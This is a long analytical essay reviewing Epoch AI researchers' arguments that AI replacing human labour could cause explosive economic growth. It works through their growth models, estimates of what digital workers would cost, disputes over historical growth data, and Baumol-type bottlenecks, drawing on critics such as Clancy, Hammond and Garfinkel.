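# How Epoch researchers weigh economic history in the case for explosive growth from AI

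## The review's question and its two main growth models

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, doubling about every 23 years. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could raise that rate about tenfold once it can do nearly all the work that people do now. Output would then double in under three years. This idea follows from fairly ordinary growth theory. In most growth models, human labour is the one important input that an economy cannot buy more of. AI of this kind would substitute for human labour, and an economy could buy more of it.

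Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined three arguments for explosive growth from AI and nine against it, and tried to quantify them. They first posted their paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, in September 2023 and revised it in July 2024. They call growth explosive when gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year) exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Growth that only recovers lost output therefore doesn't count. If a war cut output from 100 to 60 and rebuilding raised it to 80 the next year, output would have grown by a third but would still be below its earlier peak. A single year above the threshold is enough, so the definition covers short bursts as well as lasting changes.

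In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modeled how machines that replace workers could affect growth. In his model, machines first take the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, and later take most jobs. Output grows at 4.3% a year before the change and about 40% after it, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was then improving. Tom Davidson returned to the question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's work. He used the same 30% threshold as Erdil and Besiroglu and, by their account, gave explosive growth this century a 30% probability if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They consider the odds about even.

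### Inputs, returns to scale and two kinds of growth

Growth models treat output as the product of labour, capital (machines and buildings) and ideas. Economists measure ideas by total factor productivity, which is how much a given set of workers and machines produces. Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and two ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day. Adding an identical bakery brings the total to 2,000. Doubling the bakers and ovens doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Ideas work differently because both bakeries can use the same recipe. If the owner also doubles the effort put into improving recipes, and each oven then yields 25% more bread, the total is 2,500 loaves. Doubling all the inputs has more than doubled output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

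Increasing returns would make growth self-reinforcing if the bakery's owner could reinvest output in all the inputs. Ovens and recipe research are accumulable, meaning that the owner can get more of them by spending more, but bakers are not, because the number of people does not rise in step with investment. This prevents growth from reinforcing itself, and AI able to replace the bakers would remove that limit.

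A closed loop can change growth from exponential to hyperbolic, as well as speed it up. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so at 3% a year output doubles every 23 years. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as output rises. If it starts at 3% and rises in proportion to output, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4, and after about 33 years output in the model is infinite. Nobody expects infinite output, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

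### The increasing-returns model

The first of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments starts from an economy in which AI has already replaced labour, so that only ideas (A) and accumulable capital (K, which now includes the computers that run the AI workers) remain:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here Y is output and I is the amount spent on research. Growth economists commonly use the second line to model how ideas grow. The term A^(−φ) slows progress as knowledge advances, because the easy discoveries are made first. The exponent λ describes crowding. If it is below 1, doubling research spending less than doubles the pace of discovery. The ratio r = λ/φ measures the returns to research, meaning how much faster productivity grows in the long run for each extra percentage point of growth in research spending.

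The authors write d for the returns to scale on all accumulable inputs together (with a single kind of capital, d is just β). Their derivation runs roughly as follows. Let the economy invest fixed shares of output in research and in capital. The growth of output is then the sum of two terms, one from new ideas and one from new capital. The ideas term shrinks as A rises, and the capital term grows as A rises. A suitably weighted average of the two makes A cancel, and what remains is a floor under growth:

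growth rate of Y ≥ constant × Y^((r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d))

The denominator is always positive, so the type of growth depends on r + d. If the sum is above 1, the growth rate rises with output and growth is hyperbolic. At exactly 1, growth can be exponential, and below 1 it fades.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their value of r from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 article *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which implies about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. At that value, a sustained doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, as in the bakery, and growth accelerates if d exceeds 0.68. The replication argument (build the same bakery again) suggests that d is close to 1 if every physical input can be accumulated. That is well above 0.68, so growth accelerates.

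The paper does not work out how fast growth accelerates. With d = 1 and λ = 1, the exponent is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18%. For the rate to rise tenfold through this feedback alone, output has to grow roughly 13,000-fold, which takes about 124 years starting from 3% a year. The paper's main text states a somewhat faster law, in which the growth rate rises as output to the power 0.32, but the derivation in its appendix supports only the slower one. Even under the faster law, a tenfold rise takes over 90 years. A λ below 1 slows the acceleration further.

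If AI replaced all human labour tomorrow, this feedback by itself would bring explosive growth around the middle of the next century, too late to support a claim about this century. An economy already growing at 10%, however, would reach 30% in under 30 years. Something else therefore has to raise growth first, and in the review it is the sheer number of AI workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek rank the two mechanisms the same way in the 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

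### The digital-worker model

The second argument leaves new ideas out altogether. Output depends on workers, human or digital (L), and on other capital:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it partly on digital workers, at a cost of c dollars each, and partly on everything else. The fastest growth comes from putting 70% of investment into digital workers. Both inputs are now accumulable and returns to scale are constant, so growth is exponential, at a rate that depends on how much the economy saves and how cheap the workers are. Erdil and Besiroglu fit A to the American economy of 2019, with about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, and get a growth rate of about 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7). Setting this to 30% gives their condition:

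c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The authors base their estimate of c on the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, is that matching a brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. At the hardware prices the authors use, this costs $15,000. The condition then holds, with no invention beyond the AI itself, if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

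This argument is attractive because it is short, but it is very sensitive to c. One of Carlsmith's higher estimates is 10^16 calculations a second, which makes a worker cost $150,000. At that price, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices.

The $15,000 also looks like the wrong kind of cost. In the equation, c is the price of adding one worker to the stock, who stays until the hardware wears out. The $15,000 comes from dividing a year of brain activity by the number of calculations a dollar buys, which gives the price of one year's work. The paper's own figures allow a correction. An H100, the leading data-centre chip when the paper was written, costs $30,000, plus another $30,000 for three years of energy. It performs 4 × 10^15 calculations a second at full speed and 1.6 × 10^15 at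 the paper's assumed 40% use. That is 1.6 brains for $60,000, or $37,500 for each worker, which requires a saving rate of 38%.

The authors acknowledge in a footnote that depreciation of about 30% a year would double the necessary saving rate from 20% to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. A chip with a three-year life depreciates at about that rate. Doubling the corrected 38% gives 76%, far above the precedents the authors cite.

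Cheaper hardware has since undone much of this. The paper cites a trend in which the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If that trend held from September 2023 to December 2026, the price fell by about 60%, and the $37,500 worker now costs about $15,000, the same figure the paper started with.

| Assumptions | Cost per digital worker | Saving rate for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
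| The paper's central case | $15,000 | 20% |
| Brain at 10^16 calculations a second | $150,000 | 100% |
| Purchase cost from the H100 figures | $37,500 | 38% |
| The same, with 30% yearly wear | $37,500 | 76% |
| Purchase cost at the trend price for December 2026 | about $15,000 | 20% |
| The same, with 30% yearly wear | about $15,000 | 40% |

Only the first of these saving rates is the authors' own figure; the others come from putting different costs into their condition. The last row is probably the fairest reading of the model today, and its saving rate is demanding but not absurd, but it depends on the lower brain estimate. With the higher estimate, even at the 2026 price, an economy would have to save all its output to meet the condition, before allowing for any wear.

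The need for robots could greatly raise c, the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial machines at about $100,000 each, and if each $15,000 AI worker needed one, the necessary saving rate would exceed 80%. But robot prices may fall steeply as use spreads, and much work doesn't require a body. Heavy demand for chips could also raise c. On the other hand, c could fall because a developer can train one AI system, choose the best version and copy it endlessly, and because software may come to use computation more efficiently than brains do. Nobody knows c to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold fall, from $15,000 to $1,500, would cut the necessary saving rate from 20% to 4%.

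Chip factories and power stations also take time to build, so an appendix to the review models investment that responds gradually. With a lag of about three years, growth is 62% of the simple prediction. The review treats this effect as small beside the other uncertainties. But its central case is exactly at the 30% threshold, so the same lag would reduce growth to under 19%.

Adding AI workers also differs from adding people because AI workers do not consume, at least in this model. A world with twice as many people may make twice as much of the same things, with each person consuming as much as before. Explosive growth from AI would instead require the same human population to consume vastly more. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this may be harder without new and better products, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output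 many times over with no new technology, if resources allowed. This reply seems right but incomplete. They do not strongly endorse the model's conclusion, but take it as evidence that explosive growth is not unlikely.

### If research is harder than the estimates imply

One of the nine counterarguments in the review is that the returns to research, r, may be lower than 0.32 or may fall as science advances. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "very unlikely" (a probability of 1% to 10% on their scale) that this would block explosive growth. They reply that low returns to research stop the acceleration only if d is also low, and that the digital-worker model does not depend on research progress. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper, gives the same reply.

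The reply makes a good case that growth would accelerate, but a much weaker one about when. If r were 0.16 and d were 1, their sum would still exceed 1, so growth would still accelerate. But under the same assumptions as before, output would have to grow about 18 million-fold, instead of 13,000-fold, for the growth rate to rise tenfold. The argument would then depend entirely on the digital workers, and so on the brain estimate and the saving rate.

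The estimate of 0.32 is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of measuring r and tries them on American productivity, computer chess and other software. The simplest method divides the growth of output by the growth of research input, but both are hard to measure. A chess program may improve because more people work on it, because its developers have more computing power for experiments, or because of discoveries in neighbouring fields. Productivity is even harder to measure because economists have to infer it from a model. One set of estimates has Chinese productivity growing by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another has it barely growing. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than the assumption that research effort makes no difference. This is a notable admission,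 because two of the three need a value for r in their main argument. The true value could as easily be higher than 0.32 as lower.

Samuel Hammond objected to the whole approach in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He describes explosive growth as a trivial consequence of a "knife-edge" in models where output depends only on accumulable inputs. Growth eventually dies away if the exponent on those inputs is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1, so on this view the modeller assumes the conclusion by choosing the exponent.

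The objection that explosive growth requires an exact parameter value does not apply to the increasing-returns model. Hyperbolic growth in that model requires only that r + d be greater than 1, and with d near 1 the margin is about 0.32. Steady exponential growth does require an exact value. The digital-worker model assumes exactly constant returns, but small departures from that assumption make little difference over the relevant period. With d at 0.9, a growth rate of 30% would fall to about 23% by the time output had risen tenfold, and explosive growth would already have occurred by then.

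Hammond has a better point about r itself. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. The estimate of 0.32 already reflects this, so the finding alone is no objection. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by a little over 5% a year, and 0.32 times that is productivity growth of about 1.7%. But Hammond expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He compares them to the guest workers of Qatar, whose supply is so large that one more adds very little. The comparison is imperfect, since machines and buildings grow along with the workers in the review's models. Still, an estimate from an economy whose research effort grows by 5% a year is weak evidence about one where it grows by 50%.

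He also argues that increasing returns in one firm or city need not add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria that keeps improving its pizza will eventually find that its customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with those. Some growth models include this effect, so that a larger research workforce spreads over more products without speeding up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer semi-endogenous models, in which lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers, and cite studies finding that these fit recent data better. Even Hammond expects a speed-up from AI that "could be quite dramatic". He cannot imagine growth of 30% "on a sustained basis", but that is more than the review's definition requires.

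### Automating AI research first

A single r for the whole economy hides large differences between fields, and AI companies are automating their own field fastest. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors and model two feedback loops. Better technology in one sector speeds research in the others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning unbounded growth in finite time, within six years.

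The gap between six years and 124 comes mostly from software, where an improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers at once, with no factory to build. If computing power is fixed, however, the feedback loop depends on ideas alone. In the review's terms, d is then zero, and an explosion requires r to exceed 1. Whether it does is disputed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an estimate in which bottlenecks in computing power cut the returns about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and colleagues can still get an explosion with a figure like that, because the other sectors and the growing economy make up the shortfall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats higher output as a possible way around shortages of computing power and data. It also distinguishes feedback, which AI has had for a long time, from an explosion, in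 which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

All these models treat λ as constant, so each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, which may be well under 100%, however large the effort already is. Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, now rejects this assumption. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes a related assumption. The benchmark model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper finds this implausible.

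Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how quickly people and machines get better at dividing research up and combining the results. If this ability grows as fast as research effort, the usual conclusion holds. If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than the technology it serves, an explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Researchers have barely studied which of these cases holds. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

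## What the record of accelerating growth is used to show

World economic growth has sped up enormously since farming began, which makes a further acceleration easier to believe than if growth had always been steady. Erdil and Besiroglu use this record to test their growth model, to argue that a tenfold acceleration is not far-fetched, and to estimate how often accelerations stall. They also have to explain why electricity and computers did not speed growth up.

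For most of the farming era, growth was too slow to notice within a lifetime. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, estimates that technology improved by under 3% per century before the year 200 and by 8% per century from 800 to 1600, compared with 2% a year today. British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, according to Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Even in its strongest years, Britain's whole economy grew by only 2.3% a year (Rinehart 2026, *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*), about as fast as the American economy since 2000. American income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for more than a century. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that world growth rates have risen by a total of 1.5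 orders of magnitude since the farming era, or about 30-fold, which would mean a rise from roughly 0.1% a year to 3%.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for accelerating growth. Farming societies lived close to subsistence, so when better tools or crops raised output, population grew until income per person fell back. More people thought of more improvements, which raised output again, and each round went faster than the last. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order.

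The loop broke with the demographic transition, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous. AI workers could restore the loop, because extra output could be used to make more of them.

### Three tests of the growth model

The increasing-returns model is a semi-endogenous growth model. Erdil and Besiroglu say such models explain why growth accelerated while food supply limited population, why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, and why it has never stayed above a few percent a year for long.

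Kremer's model was meant to explain the early acceleration, so fitting it counts for little. It is also less certain than it seems that the review's version fits it. A farming economy cannot make more land, so by the condition r + d > 1 its growth accelerates only if the returns to research, r, exceed the exponent on land in production. Economists who model such economies often set that exponent at about 0.3, and the review's r is 0.32. With those values and λ = 1, a 250-fold rise in population, roughly the increase from the start of farming to 1800, raises the growth rate by only about 40%. If the early figures are right, the growth rate actually rose many times over.

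One solution is to suppose that r was higher in the past, when ideas were easier to find. But that would mean r has fallen, and it may fall further once AI multiplies research effort. The alternative is to assume a much smaller exponent on land, about 0.12, which seems low for farming societies.

The end of the acceleration is better evidence. A hyperbola fitted to the earlier record would have reached infinite growth early in this century. The semi-endogenous model avoids that false prediction by attributing the slowdown to slower population growth, which demographers can observe independently. Still, this is a single turning point, and the model assumes the fall in birth rates rather than explaining it. The model also cannot explain on its own why American growth stayed so steady. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s,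 several times faster than the population, because a rising share of people went into research. That share cannot rise forever, so the steady 2% growth is probably not the model's long-run rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the limit on growth in an appendix. People can only reproduce so fast, and if ideas come from people, population growth limits output growth. The appendix takes values from surveys of research productivity that imply r = 1, so ideas grow exactly as fast as population, at a rate n. With exponents of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, the growth of output is

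growth of Y = n + 0.3 × growth of K + 0.7 × n

In the long run, capital grows as fast as output. Setting their growth rates equal gives 0.7 × growth of Y = 1.7 × n, so output grows about 2.43 times as fast as population. The paper prints this multiple as 1.5. Its formula for capital gives 2.43, but its formula for output leaves out part of the sum and gives 1.43, which happens to be the multiple for output per person at these values.

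The correction does not weaken the model. World population growth peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the 1960s, so the limit becomes about 5% instead of 3%. World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. However, the review's main argument uses an r of 0.32, not 1, and with that value the corrected equation gives 1.46 times population growth, almost exactly the printed figure.

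The model is therefore compatible with a limit of 3% or 5%, depending on which of the authors' two values is used. They claim only that growth should be "on the order of" population growth, which is too loose to distinguish their theory from others that predict single-digit growth. Besiroglu uses the phrase even more loosely in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, where he describes 3% growth in the leading economies as being on the order of their population growth, although most of those populations grow by less than 1% a year.

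### The dispute over the early figures

David Roodman's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola to the whole record. He used estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BC and added random shocks to the curve, so that a plague or a lucky century could push growth off course for a long time. His median date for growth to become infinite was 2047. Because the model specifies how large the shocks usually are, he could also use it to assess how surprising each period was. Besiroglu calls the report his favourite empirical work on growth theory.

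In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind such curves, including several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not yet analysed. He found very little support for the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, which agrees with the calculation about land above.

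Small errors in population estimates can greatly change the growth rate calculated over such periods. If 200 million people were alive in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500, population grew by about 0.054% a year. If the population in the year 1 was instead 300 million, growth was half that. Historians' estimates for the year 1 differ by at least this much, so nobody can say with confidence whether growth in those fifteen centuries was faster than in the millennia before. Some of the estimates also come from writers who filled gaps with their own assumptions about how populations grow, so a model may fit them only because it makes similar assumptions.

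In a long reply beneath Garfinkel's essay, a commenter accepts most of this but still defends continuous acceleration. The commenter argues that growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better, and that a history of separate phases, each with constant growth, fits those years badly and needs more adjustable parameters. AI Impacts, in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, likewise found the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend when it plotted output against doubling time, though it describes the plot as very crude. The commenter seems right that Garfinkel has not refuted the hyperbola. But the years since 1500 consist largely of the Industrial Revolution and the period leading up to it, when both views predict acceleration. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which story was more plausible to begin with.

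A history of separate phases would not rule out another acceleration either. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* describes the main alternative to smooth acceleration as three phases: before farming, after farming and after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson fitted phases of this kind in 2000 and concluded that another could begin within a century, with output doubling about every two weeks. There is very little support for this forecast, since two past transitions provide almost no evidence about the size of a third. Besiroglu adds that when Roodman replicated Hanson's paper, he traced one of its results to the software's limited numerical precision.

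Some explanations of the Industrial Revolution do not treat the number of thinkers as the main cause. DeLong asks whether farming societies stayed poor because they had too few "thinking heads" or because their rulers scorned any innovation without an immediate political use. If the rulers were to blame, adding thinkers, human or artificial, may do less for growth than Kremer's model implies. *Explosive growth from substitution* recommends finding the key mechanism of the Industrial Revolution and estimating how far it operates today. That would be a better guide than growth rates alone, but economic historians have not agreed on the mechanism.

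Erdil and Besiroglu concede that there is "reasonable debate" about how well gradual acceleration fits the distant past and how reliable the data are. In the interview, Besiroglu says the data "isn't great". They also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers. But they say their argument would remain persuasive even if the model described economic history poorly.

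Neither the replication argument nor the digital-worker model depends on ancient populations, and their estimate of r comes from modern American data. But the long record seemed to provide evidence that modern data cannot, that ideas keep pace with the number of minds when that number rises hundreds of times over, as explosive growth requires. Without the record, the case for continuing acceleration depends on an r estimated from a few decades of slow-moving data, and Erdil's own later work found r hard to estimate precisely. The arithmetic still holds, but there is much less reason to trust its results so far outside the tested range.

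### Whether a tenfold acceleration has a precedent

Even a vague record might show that large accelerations can happen. Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated this in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), published in the magazine *Asterisk* a few months before the review appeared. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, worried about using growth models so far outside historical experience. Besiroglu replied that growth had sped up about as much twice before, with farming and then with industry, which made such an acceleration "something of a historical norm". He also pointed to the double-digit growth of China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore as they caught up with richer countries. He wanted these cases to rule out a very low starting probability of explosive growth, so that people would judge the arguments about AI on their merits.

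Clancy accepted that past accelerations and catch-up growth give some reason to think growth could accelerate again, but he noted that economists don't usually attribute any of these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. The Asian economies could import machines and methods that others had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do. Their growth shows how fast an economy can build factories and adopt known technology, so it supports the digital-worker model, which needs no new ideas, more than the increasing-returns model.

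In the later interview, Besiroglu goes further, saying that "this constant growth rate itself is a break from the historical norm." He extends the pattern to biology, where the total mass of living things and the amount of computation in animal brains probably also doubled faster and faster. On this view, explosive growth would resume an old trend, and it is steady growth that needs explaining.

The record of past accelerations is weak evidence that another is coming soon. Two accelerations in about ten thousand years, if counted separately, would suggest a chance of around 2% in any given century. The probability rises only if AI gives a reason to expect the next one now, and that reason comes from the models. If growth follows a hyperbola, the waiting time shortens as the economy grows, but this assumes a smooth curve, which Garfinkel disputes. The more modest claim from 2023, that nobody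 should start from a probability near zero, is much better supported.

Comparing growth rates by their ratio also makes the precedent look stronger than it is. Britain's annual growth per person rose about 15-fold, but it started so close to zero that even a small rise was a large multiple. The increase was just under one percentage point, whereas a tenfold increase from 3% would add 27 points.

Clancy returned to the question in July 2026, responding to advocates of explosive growth who often say that somebody in the 1700s would have found modern growth as hard to believe as people now find 20% or 30%. He answers that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, single years with ten times the long-run average growth were fairly common, because when the average is 0.07%, that takes growth of only 0.7%. Such years are much rarer today. He then measures the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution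 as a multiple of the typical year-to-year variation in growth at the time, and applies the same multiple to present-day variation. By this measure, an equivalent acceleration would bring growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

Clancy's result works well against the argument from incredulity. A Briton in 1750 had lived through plenty of years of 1% growth, while no one in a rich country has lived through a year of 30%. The result is less convincing as a measure of how large the Industrial Revolution was. After 1850 bad years no longer cancelled out the good ones, and sixty years of growth averaging 1% would have looked extraordinary against any earlier sixty years. Many of the good years before industry must also have been recoveries from bad harvests, which the review's definition of explosive growth would exclude. Nor is 2.8% a forecast of what AI will do, since year-to-year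 variation depends on weather, wars and business cycles, none of which determines how much output a new kind of worker can add. Clancy's result removes most of the support the Industrial Revolution seemed to give the 30% figure, but it does not affect the growth models.

### How often acceleration stalls

The same record is also evidence that acceleration can end, and Erdil and Besiroglu quantify that risk. Growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating, because population no longer rose with output. A shortage of some other input that money cannot increase might stop the next acceleration.

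To estimate the chance, they use a formula that Jaime Sevilla and Erdil published at Epoch AI in 2022, a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of an event from very few past cases. Suppose an event has happened once over a stretch of length T. The formula puts the chance of getting through a further stretch t without another at 1/(1 + t/T). Here the stretches measure acceleration, in orders of magnitude, instead of time. One bottleneck appeared over 1.5 orders of magnitude, and explosive growth requires one more:

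chance of a new bottleneck = 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 1 − 0.6 = 40%

The answer does not depend much on the poor early data. The chance is 50% if growth has risen only tenfold since the farming era, and 33% if it has risen a hundredfold. The answer depends more on what counts as a bottleneck. If the record contains two bottlenecks instead of one, the fuller version of the formula gives 64%.

Erdil and Besiroglu then discount the 40% and judge it "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10% to 33%, that scarce inputs will block explosive growth. One of their reasons is that returns to scale on labour and capital appear well above the 0.68 that acceleration requires. This shows that growth would begin to accelerate, which is not in dispute here, but they admit that the acceleration might be short and end before growth reaches 30%. A better reason is that replacing human workers with digital ones could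 produce a burst of growth even if a bottleneck came later, provided the digital workers are cheap enough.

They also find no convincing candidate for the next bottleneck among land, energy and capital, but people have been bad at predicting bottlenecks. In 1798, Thomas Malthus expected food to limit population, but Kremer's loop eventually broke because people with plenty of food chose to have fewer children. Besiroglu seems to accept this point, saying in the interview that a stall deserves some credence even if nobody can identify the limit. Lowering the 40% to somewhere in the upper part of the researchers' range looks reasonable, but lowering it to 10% does not.

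### Why electricity and computers did not speed growth up

Many economists consider recent history the most relevant. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers all transformed daily life without visibly raising the growth rate. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) makes this objection to a forecast that AI would bring American growth above 20% within ten years. Electric power and consumer goods completely changed how people lived in the fifty years after 1870, yet the blog's author knew of no extreme growth figures from the period.

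Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a sound argument about technology in general. They would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth. AI differs, in their view, because it would replace labour, the input that investment cannot expand. Labour earns about 65% to 70% of world output, by Besiroglu's estimate. Electricity made workers more productive without increasing their number. They therefore think it "very unlikely" that the objection adds anything once one has accounted for specific obstacles such as regulation.

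In the interview, Besiroglu says it is no surprise that computer chips had not yet transformed growth, because most of the world's economically useful computation still happened in human brains when he spoke. He makes a partial exception for farm machinery, which replaced workers in what had been a very large part of the economy. That process took generations, and growth stayed steady throughout.

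The answer is a good one, but it reverses how the researchers use history elsewhere. They cite the long acceleration as support for the growth model, but here they use the model to set aside a century in which growth did not accelerate. This is legitimate if other evidence supports the model well enough, and the three tests provide only some support. Evidence from present-day AI can't settle the question yet either. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators, found no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026, but the argument concerns AI that can do nearly all human work.

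The recent record is harder to dismiss if AI takes over work gradually. In the 2023 debate, Clancy pointed out that machines have long been replacing human effort, in calculation as well as on docks and assembly lines, and that displaced workers moved to tasks machines could not yet do. Growth remained at about 2% a year while this happened.

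## Baumol effects and tasks that stay with humans

Economists call the drag on growth from tasks that are slow to improve the Baumol effect. William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it ever did, while factory goods keep getting cheaper. People spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever machines make cheap, and growth comes to depend on the tasks that stay slow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation, and show that growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, if a few essential tasks are hard to improve.

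When Clancy and Besiroglu debated explosive growth, Clancy gave a simple version of this model. Inventing enough new technology for 2% growth takes many tasks, all of them necessary. Inventions also get harder, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced workers retrain for the rest, each remaining task gets about 1% more workers. That is just enough to offset the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2%. Even automating half the tasks at once would only double the pace of invention, because people would still have to do the other half.

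The model fits the steady growth of the twentieth century, partly because it assumes, without explaining why, that automation keeps pace with the rising difficulty of invention. But it shows that steady growth and steady automation are compatible. In this model, AI can cause explosive growth only by automating tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or by automating all of them.

Clancy doubts that either will happen, because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may lag behind software. Many jobs leave no records to train on, so an AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Some intelligence goes into competing efforts that cancel each other out, such as rival advertising campaigns. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks all of them together probably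 would.

Besiroglu replies that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around it, while an AI able to do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once. Slow experiments could also run side by side, with engineers launching a hundred rocket designs together instead of one a year. This is convincing for rockets, but less so for a drug trial that measures how patients are doing after five years. Clancy's list also has a weakness, since it doesn't indicate how large the bottlenecks are.

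### How much a few human tasks would hold back output

Erdil and Besiroglu try to measure this in their third argument for explosive growth. They divide the economy into a very large number of equally important tasks and combine them as follows:

Y = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here I is the input to a task, such as labour, and ρ is a negative number that sets how strongly tasks depend on each other. When ρ is close to zero, having more of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task determines total output. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

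Now let AI supply almost unlimited input to every task except a fraction f. Because ρ is negative, a huge input raised to the power ρ is almost zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the average. If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/f times its earlier input. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f = 10% and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. If nobody moved to the tasks that AI cannot do, output would rise only 10-fold. The other factor of ten comes from having ten times as many people on those tasks, which would take a lot of retraining if the work is surgery or plumbing.

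This is a level effect, a one-time rise in output, but a large rise over a short period can still count as explosive growth. A 100-fold rise spread evenly over 20 years means growth of 26% a year, and over 30 years it means 17%. For growth to average 30% a year, the rise has to happen within about 17 years. In the authors' hard case, with f = 25% and ρ = −2, output rises only 8-fold, so the rise would have to happen within about eight years to average 30%.

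Clancy's example is the extreme case of the same formula. If no task can substitute for any other, the elasticity is zero and output rises by a factor of 1/f, so automating half the tasks doubles it. Even then, an economy in which people still did a tenth of the tasks could produce ten times as much as before. Such bottlenecks limit the total gain but still allow a period of very fast growth.

### How cheap automated tasks become, and how well others replace them

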